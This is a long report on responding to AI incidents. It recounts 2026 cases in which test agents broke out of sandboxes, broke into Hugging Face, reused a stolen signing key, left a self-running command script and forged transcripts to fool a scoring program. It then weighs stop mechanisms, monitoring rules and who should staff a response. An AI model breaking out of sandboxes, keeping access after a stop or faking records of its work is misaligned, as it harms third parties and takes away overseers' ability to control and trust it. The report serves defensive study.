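These incidents suggest that people who know a system in detail can still be wrong about it. If a responder in April had received an alert and asked either company whether the test had internet access, the people who knew the test best would probably have said no. The responder could have got the right answer by trying to reach an outside website from one of the test machines. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

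Nobody noticed the episode for about three months, so there was no response to assess during that time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed it either. Only one part of it was contained at the time, a malicious software package that Claude had uploaded to PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, and nobody there needed to know that an AI model had written it. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

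Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified all three incidents the next day. OpenAI's on-call staff had arguably seen clearer signs of trouble on 27 June and let their run continue. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic's staff knew more about their systems, because Anthropic made its decision two days after OpenAI had publicly shown how badly such an incident could end.

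Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations about the incidents on Monday 27 July, three days after it identified them. It doesn't give a reason for the interval, which included a weekend. It describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but the company is judging its own conduct, and one of its models continued an attack after identifying the target as real.

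### Late notices and company priorities

OpenAI also had to notify organisations other than Hugging Face. It said in a statement that its models might have bypassed safeguards on other organisations' systems or made their services less available, according to *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor* in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments, universities and public institutions. OpenAI found these cases by reviewing what its agents had done on the internet during training and testing.

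To send such a notice, someone must find the activity in the logs, work out whose system it touched, judge whether it could have done harm, and have the authority to tell the owner. Specialists can help with the first three steps. A notice could equally be late because the company didn't search its logs until after a larger incident, or because it took a long time to decide to send the notice. OpenAI didn't attribute the timing to a lack of expertise in its statement, and the delay alone isn't enough to infer one.

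Some OpenAI employees think the company's priorities were the real problem. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no further security measures.

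The reporters saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously and no link has emerged between this exchange and the decision on 27 June. If the account is right, people at OpenAI had identified the missing safeguard in advance, but the company lacked the will to add it. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, made a related criticism when he left. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thinks that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear and that AI developers should learn from experts in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation.

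Priorities could also explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. A responder who knows that executives want a test finished quickly may hesitate to stop it, even if she understands the system well. More training wouldn't remove that pressure, but an explicit right to pause a run without an executive's approval might.

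## Whether an AI system can be stopped safely before it is understood

A responder who is allowed to pause a run also needs to know that pausing it won't make things worse. If anyone could safely stop any AI system, a response team could stop it first and investigate afterwards, and would need much less knowledge of the system. Software has an advantage here over a reactor, which keeps producing heat after shutdown, and an airliner, which can crash if its engines stop. But anything an agent has already started on other machines can continue after the model stops.

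### What each stop leaves behind

Responders at an AI developer have at least six kinds of stop:

| Stop | What it halts | What it may leave running | What safeguard or evidence it may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one run | The agent's next steps in that run | Programs the agent has started elsewhere, and all other runs | Data held only in the machine's memory, or a monitor on the same server |
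| Halt a type of evaluation | Every run of that test | The same model in training or in other tests | The memory of many machines at once |
| Revoke credentials | New logins with those keys and passwords | Sessions that are already open, and keys nobody knows about | Monitors and log forwarders that use the same key |
| Cut network access | Traffic across that boundary | Work inside the sandbox, and programs already placed outside it | Logs and alerts that travel over the same connection |
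| Lock the weights | New runs of that model | Runs that have already loaded the weights, and copies elsewhere | Monitors built on the same model, and investigators' chance to rerun it |
| Roll back a deployed model | New answers from the faulty version | Tasks that earlier answers set in motion | Safety fixes that came with the update |

The last two columns list possibilities. For example, whether revoking a key disables a monitor depends on which programs at that company use the key.

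OpenAI used all of these except the last after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that on 20 July it blocked ExploitGym so that nobody could start the test. Agents had also misused Artifactory during ordinary training runs, so OpenAI first blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes and later removed Artifactory from them. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking, and of models derived from it, which required knowing which models those were.

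Cutting the agents' network access during the break-in would not have stopped everything they had started. On 11 July an agent installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched a file of commands every five seconds and carried out any new ones. If OpenAI had disconnected its agents that evening, they could no longer have sent the script commands, but it would have kept running on Hugging Face's servers.

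Revoking credentials worked less well than it seemed to in early July, because agents later reused a stolen signing key to make new credentials. Locking the weights is the slowest of these ways to stop a system, because a program that is already running has its own copy of the weights in memory.

A hasty stop can also destroy evidence. OpenAI kept copies when it removed the agents' files from their outside storage account. If responders had deleted the files without copying them, they might have lost the credentials that connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's.

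### The 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI described a rule that lets responders act on an alert before they understand it. AI monitors check a model's reasoning and actions, and when one flags something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

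The rule shifts the burden of proof to staff who want a run to continue. Under it, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, which would have been difficult because the activity was real. However, the rule might not have covered that alert, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning and the alert came from a network security tool.

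Responders need less knowledge to stop a run than to let it continue. A responder who doesn't know what a hacking test allows may be unable to resolve an alert about a stolen password within 30 minutes, and should then pause the test. If such alerts are common, the company will lose a lot of testing time, and staff may start to dismiss alerts too easily.

An incident on 20 September was an early test of OpenAI's new approach. An agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post without using the internet. But it reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up websites' network addresses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the agent tried a simple question about France and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. An automatic stop should have ended the run but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand two and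 a half hours after the alert.

The delay came after detection. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, the monitoring system raised the alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a human reviewer began work three minutes later. If the 30-minute rule applied, the run went on about two hours too long.

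Neither report explains the delay. Mediafax adds that OpenAI found it had misread some alerts in cases like this one. When an agent didn't get the information it requested, OpenAI assumed the attempt to get out had failed, although the agent's requests had reached outside services. A reviewer who makes this mistake can dismiss a real alert well within 30 minutes and believe she has followed the rule. She needs enough domain knowledge to recognize that a request can leave the network even if nothing useful comes back.

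### Making the stop reliable

OpenAI has since introduced a central stopping system called Control Room, described by the Russian outlet The Insider in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It works as follows:

1. Every research task gets its own identifier, and any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved argument that it is safe.
2. Before the model produces a response, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the task still has permission.
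3. A person, or an AI monitor, can withdraw that permission.
4. The software then refuses further requests for that task. This takes up to 35 seconds, because it stores permissions for a short time instead of checking every one afresh.
5. If Control Room itself fails, no model gets permission until it is working again.

The last step resembles NuScale's valves, which move to the cooling position when the power fails. According to The Insider, OpenAI already applies the step to research on its most advanced models and is extending it to the rest. The company also keeps checking for models that are running outside the system.

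A responder can use Control Room to stop the model without knowing which server a run is on or what the agent was doing. But the tool stops only the model, so responders still have to look for programs the agent has already started.

Companies can test in advance whether they can stop an AI system. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to every system and is no longer doing anything. The organisation should also run the drill with several agents working together, because a test of one agent can miss what they can do as a group. Recently seeing a stop work gives a response team better reason to trust it than only reading about it.

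In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding beforehand how to respond to particular scenarios and building the means to respond automatically. They want operators to be able to block or end an agent's activity after a near-miss as well as an incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later steps, which include automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. It isn't obvious which agents count as similar, since the agents that reused the stolen signing key on 19 July were running on a different model.

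The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover control failures and monitors that are down or have been tampered with. A responder can apply one without evidence that an agent has misbehaved. Such a policy follows the same reasoning as assuming a reactor's cooling has stopped when nobody can confirm it is working.

### When to pause without waiting for a specialist

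Suppose a team receives an alert and can reach a specialist in *t* hours. Pausing now prevents whatever harm would occur during the wait, but the alert may be false, and the stop may do damage of its own. The following rule is only an illustration. The team should pause now, without waiting, if

p·h·t > (1 − p)·C + D

Here *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *h* is the harm per hour if it is, *C* is the cost of a needless pause, and *D* is the expected harm from the stop itself. The left side is the expected harm during the wait. On the right, the team counts *C* only if the alert is false, because it would have to pause for a real one anyway.

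Suppose an alert has a 10 per cent chance of being real, a real incident does $2 million of harm an hour, a specialist is half an hour away, and a needless pause costs $80,000. Waiting for the specialist has an expected cost of 0.1 × $2 million × 0.5, or $100,000. If the stop itself does no damage, pausing has an expected cost of 0.9 × $80,000, or $72,000, so the team should pause. If the stop is expected to do $40,000 of damage, the expected cost of pausing rises to $112,000 and the team should wait.

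The team should wait rather than pause once *D* passes $28,000. Suppose the harm would come from disabling a monitor that watches other agents, and that an agent misbehaving unseen would cause $2 million of damage. A 1 per cent chance of that damage makes *D* $20,000, so the team should pause, but a 2 per cent chance makes it $40,000, so the team should wait. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, and a responder who is new to the system may not even know whether the monitor is on the same server. If she can find out in a minute that it isn't, she can ignore that risk and stop the run.

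The formula makes several assumptions:

- Harm builds up at a steady rate, and the stop ends it at once.
- The specialist can settle whether the alert is real and can stop the system without causing the harm in *D*.
- The team can do nothing useful in the meantime, such as limiting how fast a stolen key can download files.
- Money is a fair measure of everything at stake.

The assumption that harm is steady is the least realistic for AI agents. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face can do little damage in its first hour and still give an agent the access it needs to do much more damage later. In that case *h* should include the later damage, which favours stopping early.

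The other quantities are easier to estimate in advance. The containment decision tree that Saul recommends helps estimate *C* and *h*. To estimate *D*, the people who know the system would also have to record which safeguards each way of stopping it could disable.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule leaves out *D*, which is reasonable if engineers have already made sure that pausing a run leaves the monitors working and saves the evidence. In the first version of the example, where *D* is zero, even 30 minutes is too long to investigate before pausing. But if nobody has checked what a pause does, a team that follows the rule may unknowingly switch off a safeguard.

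Engineers can lower *D* by running monitors on separate machines with separate credentials and by saving a run's memory before ending the run. Japan AISI proposes assessing whether people can see what an AI system is doing and whether they can contain it. If a system does well on both, a responder with general training can stop it more safely and better judge how much to stop.

### Two model rollbacks in 2025

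When customers are using a model, *C* is often much larger. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that shutting a model down could disrupt critical services that depend on it, and that people disagree over whether the vendor or the customer should decide. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. Developers can often do something less drastic and go back to an earlier version, which keeps the service running. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2025, and their accounts show how much each company had to understand first.

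On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

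On 2 May, OpenAI still had only an "early assessment" of the cause. It thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together made the model sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The responders could restore the old model without knowing any of this, as long as they knew which update had come just before the sycophancy appeared, that the previous version was still available, and how to switch millions of users back to it safely.

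Anthropic had a harder problem that summer. Users began complaining in early August that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software and machines that ran the models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a version that could handle much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it worse, and it reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.
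- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made models produce text that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question.
- Also in late August, a change to how the models choose each word triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for Anthropic's chips. The models sometimes dropped the most likely word from consideration.

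The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different machines. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August complaints rose sharply, but staff didn't immediately connect them to the server change they had made that day, so they didn't know which change to undo.

Anthropic undid the configuration error on 2 September, after identifying it. The first fault needed a repair to the software that directs requests. The company began deploying the repair on 4 September and finished on 18 September. Restoring an older model wouldn't have helped, because nothing was wrong with the model.

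The compiler bug shows why a mistaken diagnosis is dangerous and why it is useful to be able to roll back a change without a diagnosis. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed a model dropping the most likely word and added a workaround. In August 2025, they believed they had found the root cause, so they fixed it and removed the workaround. The problem they fixed was real, but the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. When complaints followed, they rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5, where they had seen the bug, and then for Claude Opus 3, where users' complaints were consistent with it. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

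OpenAI's rollback is therefore the clearer case of a fix without a diagnosis. Anthropic had to do much more diagnosis before it could fix its three faults, though it restored the old code on Sonnet 4 without proof that the bug had affected that model. Anthropic's task was harder mainly because it had several small changes whose effects overlapped, while OpenAI had one obvious likely cause, a large update three days earlier. How well each company understood its models made little difference. Someone with no special knowledge of GPT-4o could have suggested the right rollback from a list of recent releases, but at Anthropic they would have needed to know how requests reached the servers.

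Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in 2026, when three separate changes made the company's programming tools worse. Companies can make rollbacks easier by releasing changes one at a time and recording them clearly, though this slows development.

In both 2025 incidents, the main harm came from bad answers, and restoring an earlier version prevented further ones. The two cases are good evidence that a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot before understanding it. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that has started to act on other systems, because an agent that has copied a password, for example, still has it after a rollback.

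### Restarting

After stopping a system, the operator eventually has to decide whether to run it again, and by then there is time to consult people who know the system. According to National Law Review, the three US agencies recommend that the operator rebuild the system from copies of the weights and software that it has verified, and fix or report any weakness the agent exploited. The operator should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. It should also record its decision and the remaining risk. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before a run resumes.

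A replay can use the agent's recorded actions, so it works even if the model might behave differently the second time. But it tests only the route the agent already took. Before OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July, a replay could have confirmed that the old routes through Artifactory were closed, but the agents would still have found new ones the next day. To anticipate a new route, someone has to understand both the service and what the model has learned to look for.

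OpenAI avoided part of this difficulty after the September incident by deciding not to resume training that model. Mediafax reports that the company plans to start a new run with additional alignment measures and tests. When OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, it kept them disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider. If a company abandons a model, nobody has to work out everything the model learned, but the company loses what it spent on training, and the new model may learn the same behaviour if its training still rewards that behaviour.

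## Whether specialists and outside experts can be brought in soon enough

A core team with general training can rely on specialists only if they answer in time to affect the decision. In the credential example, the responder should wait no more than 20 minutes for someone who knows what else uses the stolen key, or 200 minutes if she has capped the download speed. Waiting longer would be riskier than revoking the key at once. An engineer on call at the same company may well meet the shorter limit. An outside expert who still has to sign a confidentiality agreement and get a login could easily miss both.

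### Whom current guidance puts on the team

Carnegie Mellon University has AI specialists on its response team from the start. Its Software Engineering Institute launched an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023 to deal with weaknesses in AI systems that defence and national security organisations use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* lists system and database administrators, network engineers, AI practitioners, researchers who study attackers, and a team lead who can explain technical matters to the people affected. Specialists from the university and its partners join as needed.

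AISIRT works on other organisations' systems, so its members bring domain knowledge and presumably have to get much of the system-specific knowledge from the owners. After about six months, its leaders reported that cybersecurity processes were mature and should keep evolving to support AI, but that the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder. One of them expected at least 20 per cent of the team's structure to change. These early impressions date from 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

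The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives AI specialists an even larger role. It calls for organisations to assemble a team before an incident, made up of AI engineers who know the model, data scientists who know how data reaches it, security analysts with some knowledge of AI, lawyers, business managers and communications staff. It also calls for responders to "mobilize specialized resources" during triage, but doesn't specify which resources.

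In CoSAI's sample table of duties, an AI engineer declares the incident and takes the model offline, while the incident commander is accountable for both. An organisation that copied this table would need the engineer from the start, because nobody else would have the job of declaring an incident, but CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the table. It also recommends discussion exercises every quarter and practical drills that measure response times. It offers no evidence that a team with these members does better than one without them.

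Much of the discussion at NIST's May 2026 workshop, which drew more than 400 people, concerned specialists who work for other organizations. MeriTalk reports that participants wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners, and ExecutiveGov reports that they saw a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' duties and on notifying customers of incidents. A hospital that buys an AI system may have no one on staff who knows how the model works. Without such staff, it can get system-specific knowledge at 2 a.m. only if the vendor has agreed to be available then.

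Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If so, even a good on-call list won't help in the first minutes. In her workshop slides, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Andrea Brennen (2026) of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, points out that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. She recommends that every AI system have a short-term plan, written before deployment, for containing the system during that time. People who know the system would have to help write the plan, but they wouldn't have to be available when responders used it.

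Brennen leaves each organisation to decide who takes part in a response and who makes the decisions. She reports that in a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents covered by public media, 95 per cent involved no attacker. A team made up only of security engineers might therefore have little experience with the most common kind of AI failure. But successful attacks may be less likely to reach the news, and the incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before today's agents existed. The analysis also counts causes and doesn't show which teams responded well.

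The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 are more specific about what an operator should be able to do than about whom it should employ. The National Law Review summary of all ten includes drills, severity scores, a way for outsiders to report problems, and independent auditors, but no professions for the response team. The auditors do their work before an incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should assess the operator's controls, monitoring and procedures for detecting incidents.

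ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew on NIST's existing incident guidance and on experience running secure tests of advanced models. Members of a working group on AI agents also commented. This is a reasonable basis for advice in a new field, but it doesn't test one kind of team against another.

### Organisations harmed by someone else's agent

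The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents. Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that this leaves out the organisations those agents break into. He counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the actions reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face or the Australian government's Medicare portal, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time.

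The objection is partly right. The agencies recommend that an operator notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those that weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. An affected organisation can also use NIST's general guidance, which applies to almost anyone. But neither helps much while the intrusion is under way, because the people who know the agent work for another company, which may not yet know about the intrusion.

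Responders have sometimes been notified months late. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. Under that limit, the Australian responders would have had six days left to save logs from the day of the breach, and the three companies would have lost theirs by the time Google confirmed the breaches.

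Mitiga's co-founder recommends that organisations keep logs for longer, make themselves easy for AI developers to contact, and put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors. His company sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the advice on logs and contact details is cheap to follow. Contract terms are less useful, because the victim of a stray agent may never have bought anything from its developer. A victim like that must plan to contain the intrusion without help from anyone who knows the agent. Hugging Face contained its intrusion this way, but it had a security team that knew its network.

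### OpenAI's plan for who joins and who decides

A developer, by contrast, has the advantage of employing the people who trained the model and built the test. OpenAI plans to include them in its response. Its technical report describes a new procedure for misaligned models, which the company is adding to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The report mentions specialists from the alignment, safety, security and post-training teams, the last of which handles the later stages of training.

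Each team could have answered a different question on 5 July, when responders were repairing Artifactory. Security engineers could have judged whether the agents still had a way in, and post-training staff could have looked up what the model's training had rewarded. Alignment researchers could have estimated how likely the agents were to look for a new way to communicate, and safety staff could have weighed the value of the test against the risk of restarting it.

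OpenAI promises to specify which teams must take part in such a response, including "relevant security and safety personnel". It doesn't name individuals, and it doesn't say that alignment and post-training staff must always join. It also intends to settle who may do each of the following:

- pause or end the activity
- isolate systems or order other containment measures
- notify the organisations affected
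- approve a restart

OpenAI has not published who will hold these powers. It would make sense to give them to different people, because the decisions require different amounts of knowledge. A responder with general training can pause a run at night if engineers have already made pausing safe. A restart can wait until someone who knows what the model has learned agrees to it. If one group held all four powers, the company would have to either wait for specialists before every pause or let a restart go ahead without them.

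Requiring several specialists also makes a delay more likely. Suppose each specialist answers a call within 20 minutes 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If an incident requires all four of the teams OpenAI mentions, the chance that everyone joins in time is about 41 per cent (0.8^4). Giving each specialist an equally reliable backup raises that to about 85 per cent (0.96^4), but requires eight people on call. The risk of delay is another reason to let responders pause a run before the specialists arrive.

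The NRC required Shift Technical Advisors to be able to reach a reactor's control room within ten minutes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers notifying security and research staff of an alert, but its plan for bringing in other teams sets no deadline. With a deadline, the company could also measure its performance in drills.

### Three outside researchers at OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is a good example of how quickly outsiders can understand an AI incident when the company cooperates. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, which they report on in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

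The outside investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began work that evening. This was 16 days after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and nine days after OpenAI blocked the test, so their investigation can't show whether outsiders could have helped contain the incident. It also doesn't show how well OpenAI responded, because the agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its repair plans. The agents' attack on OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July was also out of scope.

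OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Each of the three researchers could have read about one transcript of that length in six days.

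Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided. They call these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the agent being analyzed had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the AI-written summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

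Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. A response team has much less time than that. It may be able to use AI to find the relevant part of a log, but someone who knows enough to spot a mistake still has to check the result before the team acts on it.

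The researchers used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that had taken part in the break-in, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. The October practices, published later, include having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with a model from a different family.

The agents also falsified parts of some transcripts. They believed that the program scoring their test would check the transcripts for cheating, and they found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one the machine had run. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained clear evidence of this. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, and they note that better forgeries would have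 been harder to detect.

A specialist who joins a response will probably start with the transcript, so she needs another record to compare it with. Network logs and records on the systems the agent contacted are useful if the agent couldn't have altered them. Determining which records the agent could have changed takes system-specific knowledge, which the specialist may have to get from the people who run the machines.

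Despite these problems, Wijk and colleagues found reason to doubt Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. The agents seemed more interested in how the scoring program worked, because many had tasks they believed were impossible and hoped to trick the program into passing them. If that is right, locking the datasets that held the answers might not have ended the attack.

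But the researchers needed OpenAI's help at almost every step. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They got the much broader set only on the third visit, in mid-August, after they had pointed out gaps. On that visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the message board, usually referred to one of the agents, not to a stage of a project as they had thought. Anyone already familiar with the board could have corrected this mistake in a sentence. The three researchers were capable, but they had it wrong for more than two weeks, though they were on site for only a few days of that time.

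OpenAI also raised the limit for the outsiders' AI agents from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, gave the outsiders a version of its model without the safeguards that had blocked some of the analysis, and made nine researchers available for questions. The outsiders could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model that had done most of the hacking, which the company had shut down and encrypted.

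### How US crash investigators borrow the manufacturer's engineers

Air crash investigators have long had to get knowledge from companies that might be at fault. The NTSB keeps a team on call that can leave for a major crash within hours. Its investigators know aviation and how to run an investigation, but they can't know every aircraft in detail. Under its party system, the board therefore invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the aircraft's manufacturer, the engine maker, the airline and the pilots' union, to send experts.

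These experts work in groups under NTSB investigators. They help collect and interpret the facts, for example by identifying a damaged part or explaining what a recorded signal means. They can propose conclusions, but only the board decides the probable cause. The board also excludes lawyers and insurers. In the Incident Command System, technical specialists likewise advise while someone else is in charge.

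The METR and Redwood investigation had a different balance of power:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB with parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The researchers and OpenAI agree on them, and OpenAI sets the dates | The NTSB |
| How investigators get evidence | OpenAI chooses to share it | The NTSB can demand it by law |
| What the company's experts do | Answer questions and prepare data | Work in groups led by the NTSB |
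| Who controls the published text | OpenAI can remove anything that isn't public | The NTSB, within legal limits on trade secrets |

Experts borrowed from a manufacturer may have a conflict of interest. In *Safety in the Skies*, a 2000 study commissioned by the NTSB, the research organisation RAND warned that a manufacturer helping with an investigation may also face lawsuits over the same crash, which gives it a reason to favour explanations that protect it. RAND thought the party system could be unreliable in complex accidents, particularly when the aircraft's design was in question. Those are also the accidents in which investigators most need the designers. RAND recommended keeping the system but adding independent experts, such as those from universities and government laboratories.

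When USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994 and killed 132 people, the NTSB needed Boeing's knowledge of the rudder to test how it could have failed. Boeing argued that the pilots might have caused the rudder's movement, while the pilots' union blamed the aircraft. In 1999 the board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. The board was able to use Boeing's expertise without accepting its conclusion, but the investigation took more than four years.

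The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* reports on a 2021 Harvard workshop about creating a body modelled on the NTSB to investigate cyber incidents. Such a body could have brought together engineers from OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. Each company knew something about the incident that the others didn't, and each had reason to challenge explanations that blamed it.

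Opposing interests don't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as Anthropic and Irregular did about the internet connection in their tests. The NTSB also arrives after the crash, so its success in finding causes with the help of local experts isn't evidence that outsiders could do the same during the flight.

### What an outside team needs before the day

Outside experts can help during an incident only if they have done most of their preparation beforehand. Suppose an expert needs two hours to agree on confidentiality terms, one hour to get accounts and three hours to learn how a company's sandbox connects to its other systems. If OpenAI had called her when the alert came on 19 July, she would have been ready at 6:03 p.m. UTC, 26 minutes after its own responders began stopping the runs. She might have been able to help within minutes if she had already signed the terms, received the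 accounts and learned how the systems connect in a recent drill.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quoted at the NIST workshop, mentions "fly-away kits", which in ordinary incident response are the portable equipment a team takes to someone else's site. A kit for AI incidents could include software for searching long transcripts and a model the team can run on its own machines. METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI for a model that would do the analysis, and Hugging Face lost time when commercial models refused to help. A kit can't include a current map of the company's systems, so the company has to keep one ready.

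Outsiders also need access to the right evidence. The transcripts OpenAI supplied had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. A responder in a hurry can't do that, so the company should record the times as events happen. It should let outsiders read the logs but not change the system, since they could disable a safeguard by accident. Their advice should then go to an employee with the authority to act on it.

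Joint exercises would show whether specialists and outside experts can be brought in soon enough. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which a security team detects a stolen credential, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The team also warns a federal partner without including the technical evidence the partner needs. The commentary recommends recording how long each decision took and whether partners received evidence they could use. An AI developer could use the same kind of exercise to measure how long an outside expert takes to find out which monitors depend on a given server.

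Independence matters much less in the first hour than later, when the company decides what caused the incident and whether to restart. If an engineer who built the sandbox knows which server the monitor is on, the team should ask her, even though she may not want to admit that the sandbox has failed. The team can limit the risk from her conflict of interest by checking her answer against a log and making sure she can't block a pause.

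Investigators' caution about their relationship with a company can also affect an investigation, even if the company doesn't pay them. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and say that nothing important to them was removed without a note in the text. An agreement made before any incident could reduce this pressure by setting out which data the investigators will get, which questions they may ask and what the company may remove.

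The independent auditors whom the agencies recommend would already have accounts and know the system, so they could probably give good advice on containment. But if they had approved a sandbox and an agent later escaped from it, they would have a reason to play down the flaw they missed, so the company would need someone else to investigate the cause.
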